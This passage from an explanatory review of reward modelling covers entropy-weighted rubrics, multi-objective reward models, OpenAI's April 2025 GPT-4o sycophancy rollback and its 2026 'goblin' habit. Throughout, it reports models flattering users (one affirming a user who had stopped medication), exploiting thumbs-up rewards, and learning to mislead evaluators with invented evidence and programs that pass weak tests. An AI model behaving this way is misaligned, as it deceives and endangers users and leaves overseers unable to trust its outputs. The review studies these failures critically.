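where H is the rule's entropy and τ, set to 2 by default, controls how strongly entropy counts. A rule with an entropy of 1 nat gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with 2 nats. Li and colleagues then train a reward model to predict the ten ratings and add its predictions with these weights. They report that their 8-billion-parameter model beat equal weights, random weights and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench's safety tasks. Those tasks test the choice between fixed answers, not the result of reinforcement learning.

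High entropy doesn't always mean that a rule is uninformative. Suppose a rule rates answers from 1 to 10. Every preferred answer gets a rating from 6 to 10, every rejected one gets a rating from 1 to 5, and all ten ratings are equally common. The rule has the highest possible entropy, yet it identifies the preferred answer every time. A rule that gives every answer a 7 has zero entropy and identifies none, but ENCORE gives it the largest weight. (The constant rating cancels out in comparisons, so it wastes weight without changing the order of the answers.)

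Li and colleagues also state a theorem that training the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss would leave a maximally entropic rule with almost no weight. But they define "maximally entropic" as not rating correct answers higher than incorrect ones, so the theorem is about uninformative rules, whatever their entropy. When all the weights start at zero, the first update to a rule's weight is proportional to its average rating for preferred answers minus its average for rejected ones. That difference is zero for an uninformative rule but 5 for the perfect rule above, whose weight would grow quickly.

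The case for ENCORE depends on the measured correlation, which comes from only ten rules, all about safety. Li and colleagues found it with different datasets and rating models. Ties can't easily explain it, because their definition of accuracy counts a tie as an error, which should lower the measured accuracy of rules with low entropy. Still, a developer needs human comparisons to check whether the correlation holds for a new set of rules, and could use those comparisons to measure each rule's accuracy directly.

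Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether separating answers more sharply trains better policies. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Its average gold score late in training was 27.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for the unmodified rubric, perhaps because it gave more weight to criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. Marks from 0 to 10 usually trained better policies than yes-or-no verdicts because they separated more answers. GRPO needs scores within a group to differ, but that difference alone doesn't show that a criterion measures quality.

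### Training one network on preferences and attributes

ENCORE uses a formula to set the weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine overall preferences and detailed ratings inside the reward model instead. Their method, SMORM, puts two scoring heads on one network. One learns from people's choices between answers, and the other predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises

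Bradley–Terry loss on the choices + squared error on the attribute ratings

Choices between answers are plentiful but don't record why one answer was better, so a reward model trained on them may learn to rely on a superficial difference. Attribute ratings are more detailed but scarce. Since both heads use the same hidden states, training on the ratings should help the network represent several aspects of quality, and training on the larger set of choices should help the attribute head score answers correctly.

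Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models and used them for PPO and best-of-n sampling on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. SMORM achieved higher gold rewards than every baseline with both methods. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models was less effective. With best-of-n sampling, it did worse than a Bradley–Terry model alone because the attribute model was weak.

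Using only SMORM's preference head worked about as well as averaging the two heads. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from training the shared network on both kinds of data, not from averaging the scores. The attribute head also improved. With the same attribute data, a 7-billion-parameter SMORM model scored answers better than a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

To explain why the preference head is enough, Zhang and colleagues prove that

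average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

where c and ε are constants. They assume that the attribute ratings are, overall, positively related to people's choices. A higher preference score then guarantees a higher minimum for the average attribute score, but the attribute score itself can still fall. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, raising the preference score from 2 to 4 raises the minimum from 0 to 1, while the average attribute score could drop from 3 to 1. The theorem also assumes that the hidden states have a limited size, which limits both scores, so an inequality of this form always holds if ε is large enough. It is informative only when ε is small, and the experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem.

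## Two ChatGPT reward signals that misfired, 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study over-optimisation usually choose the rewards themselves and check the results against a gold reward. OpenAI had no gold reward when two of its reward signals misfired in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. From November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, and the company traced this to a reward for one optional personality.

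### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fullest account of the first case. OpenAI began rolling out a ChatGPT update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

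By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The April update was one of a series of updates to GPT-4o. For each one, OpenAI often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The company's reward signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used more recent data and memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to another.

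### What OpenAI reports and what it believes

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward and that the model became more sycophantic, but it is more tentative about the cause. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its early assessment, each change may have played a part, and user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

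The explanation fits how weighted sums work, since an added reward can dilute the existing ones. But OpenAI published neither the weights nor an ablation, which is an experiment that repeats the training without one component. An ablation of the thumbs reward would have shown how much of the flattery came from it.

Other causes are therefore still possible. Georgetown Law cites an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The new system prompt on Sunday night reduced much of the problem, but this doesn't prove that the original message caused it, because a prompt can also suppress a habit that a model learned in training.

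It is also unclear what was new about the thumbs reward. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as part of how it usually teaches its models, and blamed the update's focus on short-term feedback. The "additional" reward may have been a new use of data that had already influenced training. Georgetown Law writes that OpenAI put heavier weights on user satisfaction, which is more than OpenAI said. The company reported that it had added a new signal and that the old one had lost influence, but gave no numbers for either.

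### How changes that pass separate tests can fail together

Harmless-looking changes can add up to a failure, as this example with invented numbers shows. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the policy can give a candid or flattering answer. The main reward scores the candid answer 1.0 higher. One new signal scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher, and another scores it 0.5 higher. The table uses the formula for the optimal policy and assumes that the reference policy gives the two answers equally often.

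| Rewards | Candid answer's lead | Candid answers, β = 1 | Candid answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.0 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Main and first signal | 0.2 | 55% | 88% |
| Main and second signal | 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
| All three | −0.3 | 43% | 5% |

The candid answer stays ahead when either signal is used alone, but falls behind the flattering answer when both are used together. Weakening the penalty for drift from β = 1 to β = 0.1 makes the separate tests look more reassuring and the combined result far worse.

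In this example, the two signals don't interact, and their effects add up to 1.3, which is more than the main reward's lead of 1.0. A developer can predict this before combining the signals by recording how much each one reduces the lead, but will miss it if they check only which answer wins.

The real changes would have been harder to add up, because OpenAI identified only one of them as a new reward. Some may also have interacted. For instance, if a model's memory includes what a user believes, the model can better predict which answer will get a thumbs-up.

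Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the effect of such information on models that had finished training. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited undue agreement, and put a one-paragraph user profile before each one. Across 14 models, a profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often memory causes the problem in practice. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

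### A training reward that was also a launch metric

Before launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the updated model's ability and behaviour, ran safety tests, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use.

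The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, which is against its Model Spec. The testers' impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

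The thumbs data was both a reward in training and a measure of success in the A/B test. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up clicks, it should earn more of them in the test, whether or not its answers have improved. Fresh clicks from real users can still show that a policy has learned to exploit mistakes in the network that predicts clicks. But they can't reveal a difference between what people click on and what is good for them, because that difference affects the training data and the test in the same way.

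The other A/B measures, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, may also favour a sycophantic model. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. OpenAI has not said how much each measure counted in its decision.

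*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system designed for the same double use. Its reward model predicts whether users will give an answer a "love" reaction. Developers use this prediction as a training reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and to forecast whether a change to the model will please users. The overlap is greater than in OpenAI's A/B test because the same network produces both the reward and the forecast. If a policy learns to exploit the network's errors, the forecast of user approval rises too.

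### Whether human comparisons reward agreement

Human feedback other than thumbs data can also favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. It was right 71.3 percent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

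All else being equal, people were more likely to prefer answers that were truthful and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the data gave a moderate incentive for both truth and agreement.

Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when the two conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and scored answers to them with the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, partly because it favoured fuller answers and the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored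 higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 samples, so it was more persuasive than the answers a model typically gives, but strong optimisation might find similar ones.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling reduced mimicry, in which a model repeats a user's mistake without correcting it. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, mimicry increased, as did the model's tendency to praise a text more when the user liked it. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

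In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula for the optimal policy to derive when optimisation increases agreement with a user's false belief. They divide the reference policy's answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Agreement increases if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the agreeing answers. When optimisation is weak, it is enough to compare the two groups' average rewards, but when it is strong, a few very high rewards can determine whether agreement increases.

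Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. The agreeing answers average 0.3, which is lower than the corrections. If the reference policy agrees half the time, weak optimisation with β = 5 reduces agreement slightly, to 49.5 percent. Stronger optimisation with β = 1 raises it to 64 percent, because the rare high-scoring answers then have more influence. A developer who tested only β = 5 would conclude that training makes this model less sycophantic.

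Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

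As a remedy, they also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of exp(reward/β). In the example with β = 1, this penalty is 0.57 and returns agreement to exactly 50 percent. However, training needs a way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors, for instance by implying its agreement instead of stating it.

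Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a judge who shares the mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. They did not test this idea, but it is relevant to ChatGPT's thumbs data, where users judge answers to their own questions. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers instead judged answers to misconceptions that someone else had stated.

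### A later audit of preference data

Agreement can be the right response, since a user's claim may be true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore considered whether each claim deserved agreement when they audited three collections of human comparisons. For each collection, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

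| Collection | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The collections differed most where agreement was inappropriate. Chatbot Arena records votes by users of a public website, who write their own prompts. To study differences in values, Community Alignment asked annotators in five countries to compare answers. The preference for agreement may therefore depend more on who judges the answers, and for what purpose, than on a general human liking for flattery.

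A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect after training, because strong optimisation magnifies small gaps between scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the three collections, so their audit doesn't show how much sycophancy each would produce.

They did train models with rubrics, which a language model wrote for 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt never mentioned sycophancy, yet the rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that challenge the user's position. For comparison, they made a second rubric for each value that prioritised the opposite value, and trained a small Llama model with GRPO on each of the 40 rubrics.

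After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9 percent with their opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and had the same direction for all 20 values. A neutral rubric gave 37.9 percent, so emphasising a value added only about two points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked these values because they expected them to encourage agreement, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, replacing human judges with a language model doesn't remove the problem if the rubric rewards agreement.

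### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Human approval can also diverge from quality because a policy gets better at making its mistakes look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

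For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained policies with two different reward models, one learned from judgments on this task and one from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

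| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers became hardly any more correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their answers and argued more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true measure of correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

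However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. The original study still shows that a policy can raise people's approval while making its errors harder to spot, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback does this.

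*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence between satisfaction and accuracy. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80 percent of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. On the same benchmark, the model made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague wording.

### The goblins

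In the second case, ChatGPT overused the word "goblin", a habit that was easy to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes how the company traced the habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

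Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to use playful language against pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

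The prompt could explain part of this difference without any fault in training. OpenAI looked for a cause in the rewards by having Codex, its coding agent, compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

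That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how much the scores differed. The comparison also doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and a reward for playfulness would favour them anyway. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again, but it doesn't report such a test. The policy would learn the habit in either case, because reinforcement learning makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise the score.

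### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other responses. OpenAI therefore measured how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 per thousand without it. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the behaviour transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

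The formula for the optimal policy doesn't predict this because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies under one prompt should not affect the others. In a real model, the same network answers every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can also make it more likely elsewhere, unless training penalises it there.

OpenAI says the habit also spread through the training data. Reinforcement learning made goblins more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI reused some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples starts with the habit and produces even more answers that mention goblins.

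The penalty for drift offers little protection against this loop. Suppose that goblins appear in 0.1 percent of the reference policy's answers, and that the reward is just strong enough, relative to the penalty, to multiply the odds of a goblin by e, about 2.72. After one round of training, they appear in 0.27 percent of answers. If the developer fine-tunes the next reference policy on those answers, it begins at 0.27 percent, and the same reward raises the rate to 0.73 percent. A third round brings it to 2.0 percent. The penalty measures only the drift within each round, so it never counts the whole increase. If the developer then removes the reward, the next reference policy still has the habit. (OpenAI has not published the real rates, so these are invented.)

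### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 immediately mentioned goblins less often, because the prompt that had produced most of the mentions was gone. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, it found many references to goblins and gremlins, and an unusual number to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The instruction doesn't change what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command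 that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

A broad word filter would have removed good examples, because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Filtering by word also misses other signs of the same style that nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI expects its changes to make mentions of goblins less likely, but gives no measurements from a model trained after those changes.

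### What OpenAI and other developers changed

OpenAI has stronger evidence that a reward contributed to the goblins than to GPT-4o's sycophancy. For the goblins, it compared the scores a reward gave to answers with and without words such as "goblin", and tracked the use of those words through training. For GPT-4o, it published no comparable measurements of how the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scored sycophantic answers. It did not report a training run without the suspected reward in either case, so there is some doubt about how much that reward contributed.

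The sycophantic update did more harm than the mentions of goblins but was easier to undo, because users noticed the change within days and OpenAI still had the previous version. The mentions of goblins increased over several models and months, and had entered the training data by the time OpenAI understood the cause. Returning to an older model would have meant losing all the newer models' other improvements. In both cases, people noticed something odd before any automatic test detected it.

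After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. OpenAI said the goblin investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour.

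*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of conversational models in a working product, is more specific about thumbs data. Its developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with an ordinary reward model about which policies were better. As rewards in reinforcement learning, however, they were too easy to exploit, for several reasons:

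- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so the model learned to favour long answers over questions.
- Many clicks came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The share of positive clicks varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict clicks by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
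- The scores depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

After an experiment with one version failed, the developers stopped using these predictions as direct rewards. They now use them only as additional scores for ranking several sampled answers. Ranking is still a form of optimisation, but it only selects from answers that the policy already produces.

Developers who keep such a reward can audit it the way OpenAI audited the Nerdy reward, by comparing its scores for answers to the same task with and without a given feature. The comparison is simple once someone has a feature in mind. The suspicion about goblins began with a researcher who had happened to see a few.
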